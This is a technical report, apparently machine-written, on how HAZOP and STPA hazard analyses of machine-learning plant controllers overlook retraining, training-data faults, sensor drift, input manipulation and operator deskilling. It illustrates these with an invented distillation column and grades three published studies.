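# Hazards that published analyses of machine-learning process control leave out

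## How the hazards of a learned plant controller are analysed

In refineries, chemical works, power stations and waterworks, instruments measure levels, temperatures, pressures and flows, and a computer moves valves to keep those quantities near the values the operators want. Traditionally, an engineer writes the rule that turns a measurement into a valve movement. In a learned controller, an algorithm fits the rule to plant records or finds it by trial in a simulator. Engineers call the learned rule a policy.

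Companies study the hazards of a plant before they build or change it. One method, HAZOP (hazard and operability study), comes from the chemical industry, and the process-safety firm Primatech calls it the most commonly used method of its kind in the world. A newer method is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed for systems that software and people control together. Analysts have applied both methods to learned controllers. The published analyses deal mostly with problems while the controller is running, such as a valve that opens late or a signal that disappears. They often include much less on what happens to the policy, the instruments and the operators over months and years.

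### An invented distillation column

The plant and numbers in this example are invented. A distillation column separates a mixture by boiling it. Vapour of the lighter substance rises through a stack of perforated trays, and the heavier liquid collects at the bottom. The space there holds 10 cubic metres between the 0% and 100% marks, and the lowest tray sits just above the 100% mark. A steam heater beside the column boils part of the liquid and sends the vapour back up.

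The level at the bottom of the column depends on two valves, an outlet valve that lets liquid leave and a steam valve that sets how hard the heater boils. A policy adjusts both once a minute to hold the level at 50%. If the level climbs too far, liquid floods the trays and can leave through the vapour line at the top. If it falls too far, the outlet pump and the heater run dry. An operator watches the level on a screen, gets an alarm at 80%, and can switch the policy off and move the valves by hand. The screen and the alarm use the same level transmitter as the policy. A separate trip, with its own sensor, closes the feed valve at 90%, but there is no trip for low level. The arrangement broadly resembles a learned controller that ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemicals maker, has run on a real column.

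Most plants would give the outlet valve to a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here $e$ is the measured level minus the target, and $u$ is how far the valve moves from its resting position. With $K_p = 2$, the proportional term opens the valve by 10 points when the level is 5 points too high. The integral term keeps opening it while the error lasts, and the derivative term reacts to how fast the error is changing. An engineer who knows the three constants can predict roughly what the valve will do next. In their handbook on STPA, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe the three terms as beliefs about how the process behaves; if the beliefs are wrong, the loop can become unstable. Each PID controller moves one valve, and two controllers whose valves affect the same level can work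 against each other.

Model predictive control handles both valves together. The computer holds an explicit model of the column and, at every step, solves a small optimisation problem:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \sum_{k=1}^{N}(\hat h_k-50)^2+\lambda\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\lVert u_k-u_{k-1}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat h_k\le 75$$

The model predicts the levels $\hat h_k$ that would follow from a series of valve positions $u_k$, and the computer picks the series that keeps the level near 50% without large valve movements. It carries out only the first movement, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again. This method also uses data, since engineers often fit the model to plant tests, but the model, the objective and the 75% limit remain separate items that a person can check.

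The learned controller replaces all this with one function, $(u_1,u_2)=\pi_\theta(\text{level, feed flow, steam flow, temperature})$, where $\theta$ is thousands of numbers that an algorithm sets during training. The algorithm runs the function on a simulated column, scores it (high marks for a level near 50%, deductions for large valve movements) and adjusts $\theta$ to raise the score. In the invented plant, $\theta$ then stays fixed until engineers train and install a new version. The numbers in $\theta$ include no explicit rule such as "never above 75%". If the feed rises to a flow that never occurred in training, the function still returns two valve positions, and only testing can show whether those positions are good. In mixed designs, such as predictive control with a neural network as its model, engineers can at least still read the optimisation and its limits.

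### One line of a HAZOP

A hazard and operability (HAZOP) study is done in a meeting or a long series of meetings. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describe a team of about five to eight people that includes plant operators and an experienced chair independent of the operating company. The team goes through the plant drawings section by section. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the international standard for the method, calls each section a "part", though Primatech notes that practitioners say "node".

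For each node, the team states the design intent, meaning what the designers want to happen there, and then combines a guide word with a quantity to produce a deviation. The basic guide words in the standard are *no*, *more*, *less*, *as well as*, *part of*, *reverse* and *other than*, and teams can add words about timing such as *early* and *late*. *More* combined with *level* gives "high level", which Seqwater, an Australian water utility, lists among the principal deviations in its *Engineering Technical Hazard Study Procedure* (2025). The team then asks what could cause the deviation, what would follow, which safeguards exist and whether they suffice. Primatech warns that beginners write a cause or a consequence where the deviation belongs.

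For the invented column, one line of the record might read as follows.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Node | Bottom of the column, with its outlet line |
| Design intent | Level at 50%, and always between 30% and 75% |
| Guide word and deviation | *More* + level = high level |
| Cause | An extra 2 cubic metres of liquid an hour reach the bottom, and the policy leaves both valves where they were |
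| Consequence | The level rises 20 points an hour; liquid floods the trays and can leave through the vapour line |
| Safeguards | Alarm at 80% with the operator's response; separate trip at 90% |
| Action | Control engineer to check which sensors the alarm and the trip use |

The consequence entry describes a flooded column, although the trip would normally act first. Under Seqwater's rules, the team looks for causes inside the node, follows consequences wherever they lead, and records the worst outcome as if no safeguard had worked, before considering the safeguards. In the invented case, the alarm sounds after an hour and a half, and the operator then has thirty minutes to respond before the trip acts.

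According to HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, an operator who has to act is part of the safety-related system, and the typical assumption for a well-designed system is a 0.1 chance that the operator fails to act correctly. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, with regular review, may reduce that to 0.01 but no further. Using the typical figure, if the policy lets the level climb once a year and the trip fails one time in a hundred, the column floods about once in a thousand years (1 × 0.1 × 0.01). This calculation holds only if the failures are independent, but the alarm and the policy share a transmitter, as the last row of the table shows. If a false reading misled the policy, the alarm stays silent, the operator has little reason to act, and the flooding rate moves towards once in a hundred years.

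A HAZOP of pipes and vessels can list "the policy leaves both valves where they were" as a cause without examining why the policy would do so. A control HAZOP, which some engineers call a CHAZOP, examines this by applying the same method to the control system's signals, software, power supplies and operators. The New South Wales guidelines allow for such studies "in modified form", and IEC counts an individual signal as a possible part. One possible node is the level signal between the transmitter and the policy. *No* signal could result from a failed power supply, and the policy would then compute valve positions from an old value or a zero. A sensible safeguard detects the dead signal and switches the outlet valve to a PID controller. *Other than* is harder to deal with because it can mean a signal that is present and plausible but false, which the dead-signal check would not detect.

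### The four steps of STPA

STPA starts from what people want to avoid and works down towards the equipment. The analyst first settles the purpose of the study, beginning with the losses. For the column these could be injury or death (L-1), damage to the plant (L-2) and lost production (L-3). A hazard, in Leveson and Thomas's definition, is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. It has to describe the system as a whole, so "the level transmitter fails" does not qualify; that is a possible cause of a hazard. Two hazards suit the example:

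- H-1: the column holds liquid above its lowest tray (leads to L-1, L-2, L-3).
- H-2: the bottom of the column runs empty (leads to L-2, L-3).

Analysts restate each hazard as a constraint. For example, liquid must stay below the lowest tray, and if it does not, something must detect this and stop the feed.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. Authority runs down the page, from the operator at the top through the policy to the column at the bottom, with the trip beside the policy. Arrows pointing down are commands. The operator switches the policy on and off or moves the valves directly, the policy sets two valve positions, and the trip closes the feed valve. Arrows pointing up are feedback, such as the level, the flows and the alarm. An arrow means only that a channel exists. Later steps examine whether commands are obeyed and feedback is received.

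Leveson and Thomas divide every controller into a process model, which represents the plant's current state and behaviour, and a control algorithm, which uses that model to choose commands. The division fits people, who have a mental model and a set of procedures, and it fits model predictive control almost exactly. It fits a learned policy badly, because training stores whatever serves as the process model and the control algorithm in the same parameters $\theta$. An analyst therefore cannot look up the controller's estimate of how the level is behaving and has to infer it from the valve positions the policy outputs.

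The third step looks for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. The handbook's authors call the four categories provably complete. For the outlet valve, the policy might leave it alone while the level is high, open it wide while the level is already low, open it an hour late, or close it again before the level has come down. Written out in full, the first of these reads:

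UCA-1: the policy does not open the outlet valve further while the level is above 75% and rising (leads to H-1).

The phrase after "while" has to describe the true state of the column. The controller's estimate of that state comes later, among the causes. UCA-1 stays on the list despite the trip at 90%, because STPA is a worst-case method and the trip might fail. HAZOP differs somewhat here, since a team that finds the existing safeguards sufficient can record the deviation and take no further action.

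The last step asks how the unsafe action could come about, and also how a correct command could go astray on its way to the valve. The answers are loss scenarios. One for UCA-1 runs like this:

Solids block the narrow pipe that connects the level transmitter to the column, and the reading stays at 50%. More liquid arrives and the true level passes 75%. The policy still receives a reading of 50%, so it does not adjust the outlet valve. The operator's screen also shows 50%, and the alarm does not sound. Unless the trip acts, liquid reaches the lowest tray two and a half hours after the level began to rise.

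The analyst can derive from this a requirement that the control system compare the reading with the balance of flows in and out, and raise an alarm when the two disagree.

### The system boundary

Leveson and Thomas say an analyst must finish a scenario by explaining why the faulty information arose. The blocked pipe explains the wrong level reading. It does not explain why the valve stayed still, because the policy also received the feed flow, which correctly showed a rise of 2 cubic metres an hour. One plausible explanation is that the simulated level reading was always right during training, so the policy did not learn to give the feed flow much weight. An analyst cannot confirm this by inspecting the column, the valves or the control room.

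The obstacle is the system boundary, the line analysts choose to draw between what they examine and what they take as given. Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and advise including the parts over which the designers have some control. If an analysis of the invented column includes only the loop that runs the plant (the operating loop), it covers the column, its valves and transmitters, the installed policy, the operator and the trip.

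Published analyses leave out the development loop. In this loop, a database stores the plant's measurements, engineers pick the months they consider representative, and somebody cleans the records and tunes the simulator. The training run, the tests and the decision to release follow. The new policy then produces the data from which engineers will train the next one. The analyses also leave out the technician who calibrates the level transmitter, the network connections through which an outsider could reach the signals, and the manager who decides how often operators practise running the column by hand.

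Analysts choose where to draw this boundary, and some draw it wider. In *Introduction to STPA*, Thomas (2020) includes maintenance workers, an engineering manager and the plant manager in the control structure for an example chemical plant, but leaves out corporate sales and the neighbouring community. How far the rules of either method extend beyond the operating loop is a separate matter.

### Five hazards, and why a study might lack them

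Five hazards of learned controllers are easy to miss from inside the operating loop. On the invented column they look like this:

- Retraining and model updates: engineers install a new version of the policy that responds to a rising feed differently from the version the hazard study examined.
- Faults in the training-data pipeline: somebody filters out every upset as abnormal data, and the next policy trains on a column whose level never strays.
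- Sensor drift: the transmitter's reading falls a little further below the true level each month, and every single reading looks plausible.
- Input manipulation: an intruder on the plant network sends the policy a false 50%.
- Deskilling: after two years in which the policy did all the work, the operator takes over at 80% and cannot steady the level by hand.

These hazards lie in different places relative to the boundary. Retraining and the data pipeline are wholly outside it. Drift and manipulation have their causes outside but enter through the level signal, which is an arrow in the diagram, so an analyst who examines that arrow closely enough may find them. Deskilling happens inside the operator box, which every diagram has, but the diagram does not distinguish an operator in the first week from the same person two years later. The 0.1 that a risk calculation assigns to the operator does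 not account for this change either.

Published studies vary widely in how thoroughly they treat these hazards, and three grades are enough to sort them. A hazard is *absent* if the study does not mention it, and *named* if the study only mentions it, for example "model updates should be controlled". It is *analysed* if the study traces it from cause to consequence and attaches a safeguard or a requirement. An analysis of retraining, for example, might describe a new policy that opens the outlet valve later than the old one, so that the level reaches the trip several times a month. It might then require each new version to pass tests on recorded upsets and a management-of-change review (the formal check that process-safety rules require before a plant is altered) before it controls a valve. The grades do not assess whether an analysis is correct.

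A published study of the column may contain nothing on retraining, or only one sentence, for several reasons. The method may be unable to represent retraining, so that no guide word or control diagram would lead even a skilled team to consider it. The method may be able to represent it, but the analyst may have limited the study to the operating loop. The analyst may have named the hazard but not followed it up. Or the team may have analysed it fully, and the company did not publish the results.

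Each of these explanations is tested by different evidence. A limit in the method is less likely if the method's own rules cover the hazard, or if a study has used the method to find it. If two analysts apply one method to one system and only one of them finds the hazard, the boundary or the analyst is the more likely explanation. If a study names a hazard and then drops it, readers can see this in the text. Unpublished work is the hardest to check. Seqwater requires its teams to record even the deviations for which they recommend nothing, so an outsider with the full file could see what a team had considered and dismissed. But companies seldom release such files, and readers of the published literature alone can't tell a hazard that a team analysed in private from one that nobody thought of.

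## What the published analyses cover and leave out

Only two published studies appear to apply HAZOP or STPA to a learned controller in an industrial plant, based on a short search. Both use STPA and concern nuclear reactors. *Application of STPA Methodology to Safety Analysis of Operation Automation System* (Kwon, Kim and Koo, 2020) examines a neural network that handles part of a reactor start-up. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) examines what can go wrong when control passes between an AI system and a human operator. The search started from these two papers, and seven further queries, two to a preprint server and five to the open web, found no others. It barely covered water plants and ended early, so other studies may well exist.

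The queries returned some related work. *HAZOP Study of a Water Electrolysis Plant Used in Green Hydrogen Production* (Tuhi, Bucelli and Liu, 2025) covers deviations in a hydrogen plant's electrolysis equipment, not in a learned controller. *A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems* is closer to the topic because it deals with the control of a two-phase separator, a common vessel in chemical and oil processing. It models the risk mathematically when the operator and the AI disagree, but is neither a HAZOP nor an STPA. Idaho National Laboratory (INL) has worked on a reliability analysis for control systems that contain machine learning, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Idaho have assessed the cyber threats to reactor control.

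The published analyses include none of the hazard studies that companies make for themselves. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with support from the control supplier Yokogawa, describes a learned controller that runs a butadiene distillation column around the clock, but no hazard study of that column turned up. This report therefore relies on two short conference papers as evidence of a practice that mostly stays in company files.

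The grades below are based only on each study's wording and tend to be generous. A study is graded *named* for sensor drift if it mentions a sensor that gives wrong readings, and for deskilling if it mentions an operator who lacks the skill to act, even though neither passage describes a gradual decline. A stricter reader would change several of these entries to *absent*.

### A neural network for reactor start-up

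Kwon and his two co-authors work at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, and their paper runs to about three pages. Most of the system they describe is an expert system that follows the plant's written operating procedures as a set of rules. A neural network takes over where the procedures leave room for judgement, when operators form a steam bubble in the pressuriser, the tank that keeps a reactor's cooling water under pressure. Operators have many variables to adjust and do so in different ways, so the researchers wanted the network to learn a good way from data. The network has three layers of recurrent cells, which carry information forward from earlier measurements, and the prototype used a simulator of a three-loop pressurised-water reactor.

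Their STPA begins with four losses (injury or death, contamination, equipment damage, lost power generation) and five hazards. Four of the hazards describe the state of the plant, for example "Reactor temperature too high". The fifth is "AI Software failure". It is not a hazard under Leveson and Thomas's definition, because it is a possible cause of the other four.

The misplacement affects the result because Kwon and colleagues link AI software failure only to equipment damage and lost generation. A network that overheats the reactor could injure people, but their scheme treats such injuries as a result of the temperature hazard, and they derive unsafe control actions only for AI software failure.

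The unsafe control actions also depart from the handbook's form (controller, command, circumstances). The printed entries include "Insufficient planning, testing, and commissioning of AI" and a secondary computer that does not take over when the first one fails. None of them describes the network controlling a heater or valve wrongly. Most of the requirements listed opposite them just negate the fault, so that "Error in learning data" becomes "No error in learning data". The paper explains the purpose of loss scenarios but includes none. It attributes the requirements partly to a hazard analysis process for autonomous vessels, which may be why many entries would fit almost any computerised system.

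This looseness does take the study outside the operating loop, because planning, testing, documentation and learning data all belong to the development loop. Kwon and colleagues list both errors in the learning data and too little of it, so the training-data pipeline counts as *named*. To count as *analysed*, an entry would have to specify an error and trace its effect on the plant. In a hypothetical case, engineers might collect data only from start-ups in which every heater worked. The network would then have no training examples of a weak heater, and when a heater lost power, it might let the pressure fall while waiting for a response that did not come. The matching requirement would be that the data include start-ups with failed heaters, which an engineer can check, unlike a requirement of "no error".

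Two other entries are related to the hazards but don't name them. The first is "Configuration management is not working properly". Configuration management is the record-keeping that controls which version of the software and its settings is installed, and installing a new model that nobody reviewed would be one way for it to fail. But the paper never mentions a new version of the network or any retraining. The second entry calls for a design that can "detect and cope with poor and/or missing data", but it doesn't mention sensors. The paper doesn't mention cyber attack either.

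Kwon and colleagues' last safety control is a switch from automatic to manual operation when the AI software fails, and the fault they list against it is that the switch does not work. Even if it does work, the operator then has to form the steam bubble by hand, a task the researchers gave to a network because it depends on the operator's individual experience. If operators seldom do it any more, the automation has stopped them from gaining the experience that manual operation requires. Kwon and colleagues do not raise this, but they describe their table as "A part of the UCA", so the unprinted part may go further.

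### Handover between operator and AI in small reactors

Mascherona and his three co-authors, all at the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald, assume that AI is suitable for reactor control in principle. They argue that accepting it in a small modular reactor would also require safe handover from automatic to manual control and back. They point to a 2010 incident at the American plant Arkansas Nuclear One, where a transfer of control-rod operation from automatic to manual was left incomplete and power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds.

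One published analysis uses a five-level scale of automation that runs from manual control to full autonomy. Handover matters at levels 3 and 4. At level 3, the operator and the machine share control, and the operator can override the machine. The operator is expected to step in after a "fallback trigger", such as a breached safety margin, a fault in the automation, or conditions outside the design envelope. At level 4, the machine runs the process under constant human supervision.

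The STPA covers seven generic control actions, such as watching for triggers, requesting a takeover and handing control back. The unsafe versions of these actions are much closer to the handbook's form than those in the 2020 paper. The machine may request a takeover too late, when the process is already in a critical phase. The operator may take over without knowing the reactor's state, or fail to take over when requested. The machine may fail to step in when the operator is incapacitated.

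Mascherona and colleagues list the causes afterwards in a separate summary, grouped by whether they concern the AI, the human or the screen between them. They do not link any individual cause to a specific unsafe action, so although three of the five hazards appear in their paper, none is rated higher than *named*.

The analysis lists sensor faults among the causes on the AI side: feedback "can be wrong, wrongly delivered, or not delivered" because of failures in sensors or signal transmission. This category includes sensor drift but does not name it. Drift could also keep the fallback from starting, because at least two of the fallback triggers depend on measurements. If a pressure transmitter reads a little lower each month, the true pressure can pass the safety margin while the reading stays inside it. The machine then detects no trigger and requests no takeover, and if the operator's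 display uses the same transmitter, the operator has no reason to intervene either. The published analysis contains all the parts of this scenario but does not connect them.

The second hazard in the paper is "incomplete coverage in NAI training data" (NAI is narrow AI, meaning a system built for one task). The third is that "lack of proper training or experience" can leave an operator unable to interpret the triggers. That describes someone who never learned the job, whereas the operator in the invented column learned it and then lost the ability over two years while the policy ran the column. The paper comes close to this hazard when it lists too much trust in automation among the causes and says operators should stay "actively engaged", but it does not explain how engagement preserves a skill or how much of it would be enough.

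The paper mentions retraining once, in a list of AI's limitations, which states that such a system cannot adapt to new situations "without explicit reprogramming or retraining". It treats retraining as a remedy and does not consider what retraining might disrupt, such as the handover from controller to operator. In another invented example, the first version of a controller requests a takeover at 90% of a safety margin and a retrained version does so at 97%. Each version may pass its own tests, but operators who have learned to expect the earlier request would have much less time than they think.

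The paper does not cover cyber attacks, and all the wrong signals in it come from failures. The caveat about unprinted work applies here too, because "only a fragment is shown" of the paper's list of unsafe behaviours. The paper suggests a case study of automated reactor start-up as a next step. Kwon and colleagues had analysed that kind of system five years earlier, but their paper is not among the references.

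### A steel mould with an ordinary controller

If published studies miss these hazards because machine learning is new, an STPA of a conventional control loop should cover them better. *Hazard Analysis with STPA Methods* (Larit, Zennir and Rodriguez, 2025) analyses such a loop at a steel plant in Bellara, Algeria. Liquid steel runs into a mould, begins to solidify, and leaves at the bottom as a strand that driven rolls pull away. A radioactive sensor measures the level in the mould, and a PID controller changes the speed of the rolls to keep it constant. If the strand leaves too slowly, the mould overflows with molten steel. If it leaves too fast, the level drops too low, which can cause defects in the casting and wear on the equipment. The loop resembles the invented column in many ways, but it uses a rule written by an engineer instead of the policy.

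Larit and colleagues found 16 unsafe control actions and 33 loss scenarios. They worked with the plant's maintenance, safety and production staff to rank the unsafe actions by probability and severity. Four share the highest score, including an operator setting the wrong target level.

In ten of the 33 scenarios, the cause is a wrong or slow reading from the level sensor. In the first, the controller does nothing because of "incorrect sensor feedback showing level within the acceptable range", and the mould overflows or runs low. Another involves a miscalibrated sensor. The introduction also mentions that sensor drift could combine with a slow actuator to produce an unsafe command. The requirements include regular calibration and testing of the sensor, which are assigned to the first scenario. Because the analysis links a cause to a consequence and a requirement, sensor drift counts as *analysed*,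 but only barely. The analysis does not cover how fast the error might grow or how often to calibrate, and most of the scenarios do not explain why the reading was wrong.

In another listed scenario, the controller adjusts a level that was already correct because of "an erroneous software update or bug affecting the controller logic". This is the closest a PID loop comes to a bad model update. The requirements for this scenario are faster sensors and better sensor placement and calibration, none of which would stop a faulty update, so the update stays at *named*. Several other requirements also don't fit their scenarios. Operator training is the requirement for a hardware fault in the emergency closing system, and backup power is the requirement for an operator who doesn't know how long to hold an override. One requirement refers to a scenario 34, although the list ends at 33, so the numbering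 may have shifted during revision. Some hazard labels are also swapped, so that a command that risks overflow carries the label for a low level.

Deskilling is rated *named* because operators lack training in one scenario and don't know when to override in another. Deskilling matters in this plant because the operator controls the level by hand whenever the level sensor fails. As in the handover study, the operator never acquired the missing skill.

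No scenario involves an intruder. Someone who fed the controller a false level reading would cause the same overflow as in the first scenario, but calibration would not help. Larit and colleagues could have considered this, since they cite a 2021 study by Shin and colleagues that used a variant of STPA to analyse the impact of cyber attacks on nuclear plants, with a condensate-water test-bed.

### The grades side by side

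| Hazard | Kwon and colleagues, learned start-up control | Mascherona and colleagues, AI–operator handover | Larit and colleagues, conventional steel loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining and model updates | Absent. Nearest words: "Configuration management is not working properly" | Absent. Appears as a remedy only: "without explicit reprogramming or retraining" | Named: "an erroneous software update" |
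| Faults in the training-data pipeline | Named: "Error in learning data" | Named: "incomplete coverage in NAI training data" | Does not apply |
| Sensor drift | Absent. Nearest words: "poor and/or missing data" | Named, as sensor failure: feedback "can be wrong" | Analysed, thinly: "incorrect sensor feedback", with "regular sensor calibration" |
| Input manipulation | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Deskilling | Absent. Nearest words: "manual operation is not working" | Named, as a lack of skill: "lack of proper training or experience" | Named, as a lack of skill: "inadequate training on override functions" |

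Input manipulation is the only hazard absent from all three studies. Its absence from the conventional steel plant study shows that the omission does not depend on machine learning. That study also has the only *analysed* entry in the table. One study cannot show that conventional studies do better in general, and this one contains many slips, but it suggests that analysts' difficulties are not confined to learned controllers. Larit and colleagues found the software update hazard using the same four steps of STPA as the other two teams, which is evidence against a limit in the method.

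Part of the difference may come from whether the analysis covered a real plant. The steel plant exists, and its maintenance department took part in the ranking. The start-up network was a prototype on a simulator, and the handover study does not cover a particular reactor. Sensors that have gone out of calibration, software on its third version and operators who are out of practice are problems of plants that have been running for years, and an analyst of a concept has nobody to ask about them. This is a weaker explanation for leaving out cyber attack, because an attack can happen on the first day.

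### Thirty-one studies of other learning systems

A much larger set of analyses covers systems outside process control. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, searched titles and abstracts for STPA, or the accident theory behind it, together with "machine learning" or one of two related phrases. They found 144 papers and kept the 31 that actually combined the two subjects. For each paper they recorded the system, the qualities the analyst cared about (safety, security, privacy or reliability), any changes to the method, the outputs, and which processes the analyst drew as control loops.

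Of the 31 papers, 29 model only the operating process. The other two, from 2018 and 2020, also model development, and both concern autonomous vehicles. Five papers consider security, including both that model development. With numbers this small, this overlap may be chance, but an analyst who asks how someone could attack a model has a reason to trace its data back to the source.

None of the listed systems is a process plant. Self-driving vehicles are the most common subject, followed by ships and robots, and the list also includes a smart television. The survey's search may have kept plants out. Its search terms required "machine learning", but Kwon and colleagues used "artificial intelligence" in their title. The survey also excluded anything shorter than four pages. Mascherona and colleagues published too late for the survey, but they also used only "AI" in their title and abstract, so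 the same search would miss their paper today.

Analyses of plants also tend to draw the system boundary around the operating loop. Qi and colleagues argue that a learned component can fail because of its data, architecture or training, and that nobody can fully trace these causes by watching it operate. This applies to a policy controlling a distillation column as much as to a braking system. They also write that operational information is normally enough to find the causes of failure in a system without machine learning. The steel plant's faulty update and miscalibrated sensor suggest that this overstates how much operational information reveals about conventional systems.

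The proportions carry over less well. The survey did not record sensor drift or deskilling, so its figures cover only the development loop and security. A paper marked "considers security" may not have traced falsified measurements to an accident. The figure of 29 counts papers whose control diagrams leave out development, so it can include a paper that names the hazard in a list, for example as "error in learning data". Qi and colleagues also had a reason to look for gaps, because the survey introduces DeepSTPA, their own extension of the method. Their table has an entry for every paper, though, so anyone can check the count. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, have since adapted STPA to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produced the invented column's policy.

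### What official guidance names

The omissions are harder to excuse now that guidance for plant owners describes the hazards. In December 2025, CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and eight partner agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, including every controller discussed so far. The guidance contains a table of ten risks, each with its likely effects and a reference to countermeasures.

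CISA plainly describes three of the five hazards. It warns that a model is only as good as its training data and that rare safety-related situations are difficult to capture. It also warns that attackers can alter data, models and deployment software, and asks owners to include "adversarial inputs or data poisoning" when they work out how someone might attack them. It is more direct about deskilling than any of the three analyses: "Heavy reliance on AI may cause OT personnel to lose manual skills".

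CISA mostly treats model updates as good maintenance, telling owners to update their models regularly and to keep refining them with new plant data. It also recommends testing in simulation before deployment, and in one place it asks for operating bounds that would catch "model changes that impact safety and performance", so the hazard counts as *named*. It does not explain how a new version that performs better on average could behave worse in a rare upset.

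Sensor drift does not appear, though CISA does describe model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because the plant now produces data unlike the data it was trained on. On the invented column, model drift would follow if the feed changed to a heavier mixture that the old policy no longer suited. With sensor drift, the mixture and the policy would stay the same while the level transmitter read a little lower each month. Checking a model against its recent data might reveal model drift but miss sensor drift, because the recent data contain the transmitter's error. If engineers then followed the advice to refine the model with new data, they would train the error into the next version. CISA's suggestion to teach staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses would help.

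The guidance is a limited yardstick because it is voluntary, covers all kinds of AI in all kinds of infrastructure, and lists risks too generally to show how a cause would lead to harm in a particular plant. For instance, CISA does not say how many hours of manual operation would preserve a skill.

The December 2025 document also came too late to be used in any of the three analyses. Kwon and colleagues presented their paper in July 2020, Larit and colleagues published theirs in April 2025, and Mascherona and colleagues presented theirs in June 2025. The two 2025 teams had less reason to overlook cyber attack, because CISA and its British counterpart had issued joint guidelines on secure AI development in November 2023. CISA now cites those guidelines as the basis for its advice on the life cycle of an AI system.

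## Retraining and training data in deployed controllers

Following CISA's advice to keep refining a model with new plant data means repeating every stage of a learned controller's development, and faults can enter at each one. The most detailed official treatment of those stages is the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. The council wrote the guidelines for refineries and chemical plants. One of their five use cases is a system that, much like the invented column's policy, learns on a simulator how to set a plant's operating parameters.

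### The decision to retrain

Engineers may retrain a policy because the plant or its feed has changed, control has worsened, or managers want the level held more tightly. The Liaison Council asks companies to decide in advance how often or by what criteria they will update a model, and what test an update must pass. For systems that detect early signs of abnormality, it also asks for a new accuracy check and tuning after every large repair. It adds that removing or altering neighbouring equipment can matter too, because this can change the sunlight and wind, which strongly affect these models. A column's team may not hear about work on the unit next door, so the old policy can keep running a column that no longer behaves as it did in training.

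Retraining can also be the wrong response. Suppose the outlet valve on the hypothetical column begins to stick and opens only half as far as the policy commands. The level becomes unsteady, and engineers retrain the policy on the latest months of data. The new version commands twice the movement, and the level settles. At the next shutdown a fitter repairs the valve. The policy then moves it twice as far as it should, which can make the level oscillate. The engineers needed to find out why control was getting worse before they collected the data.

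### Selecting and cleaning the records

A plant's database stores each measurement under a short name, called a tag. Say the feed-flow tag on the invented column held tonnes per hour until a shutdown, when a technician fitted a new flowmeter that reports cubic metres per hour and nobody changed the tag's description. If a cubic metre of feed weighs 0.6 tonnes, a steady flow of 20 cubic metres an hour reads 12 before the shutdown and 20 after it. If engineers fit their simulator mostly to the older records, the policy they train will treat a rise of 2 cubic metres an hour as a rise of 2 tonnes an hour, or 3.3 cubic metres, and respond about two-thirds too strongly. Checks for impossible values would miss the error because 12 and 20 are both ordinary readings. A mass balance would show it, since the flows in and out would stop agreeing after the shutdown.

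Operator interventions can make the old policy look better than it was. On the hypothetical column, operators take over when the level reaches 80%, so the hardest upsets end under manual control. If the database doesn't record who was in charge, the policy appears to have brought the level back down. Deleting every manual period removes this error but also discards the upsets. It is better to keep those periods and label them. The operators' valve movements are useful for fitting a simulator because people don't follow the policy's rule, but engineers should leave those movements out when they score the policy.

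A trial in which operators must approve each recommendation leaves a subtler gap in the data. The database can't show what would have happened if operators had followed the recommendations they refused, which are the cases where an experienced person thought the policy was wrong.

Data cleaning often removes unusual periods on purpose. In its advice on diagnosing worn equipment, the Liaison Council tells engineers to collect no data during "running-in", the low-load operation that follows maintenance. That is reasonable for a model that has to recognise wear, but applying the same filter to a controller's data would delete most of what the plant recorded at low load. In its advice on operating parameters, the council instead recommends including data from start-up and shutdown when the system has to handle them. How much a filter removes depends on the plant. The council describes a refinery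 where operators switch crude oils about once every three days, and each switch takes about half a day. A filter that kept only steady operation there would discard roughly a sixth of the record.

Start-ups are much rarer on a plant that runs for a year between shutdowns. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial service that builds a controller from two years of process history. Two years of history from the invented column would include perhaps two start-ups.

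### Refitting the simulator

Even a clean and complete record is limited because the old controller produced it. That controller always responded to a high level in the same way, so the record contains little data on what happens when the valve does something else. A small model with invented numbers, which ignores the steam valve, illustrates how serious this can be.

Let $x_k$ be the level at minute $k$, in points above the 50% target, and let $v_k$ be how many points the outlet valve is open beyond its resting position. Engineers fit the equation

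$$x_{k+1} = a\,x_k - b\,v_k + d_k$$

where $d_k$ is the rise that any extra feed causes in that minute. On the real column, $a = 1$, because a high level stays high until more liquid leaves, and $b = 0.05$. Suppose the old policy, near the target, always opened the valve by 2 points for each point of level, so that $v_k = 2x_k$. Substituting this gives

$$x_{k+1} = (a - 2b)\,x_k + d_k = 0.9\,x_k + d_k$$

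The record therefore determines only $a - 2b$. The true values fit the record perfectly, but so do $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0$, which describe a column whose level returns to 50% by itself and whose outlet valve has no effect on the level.

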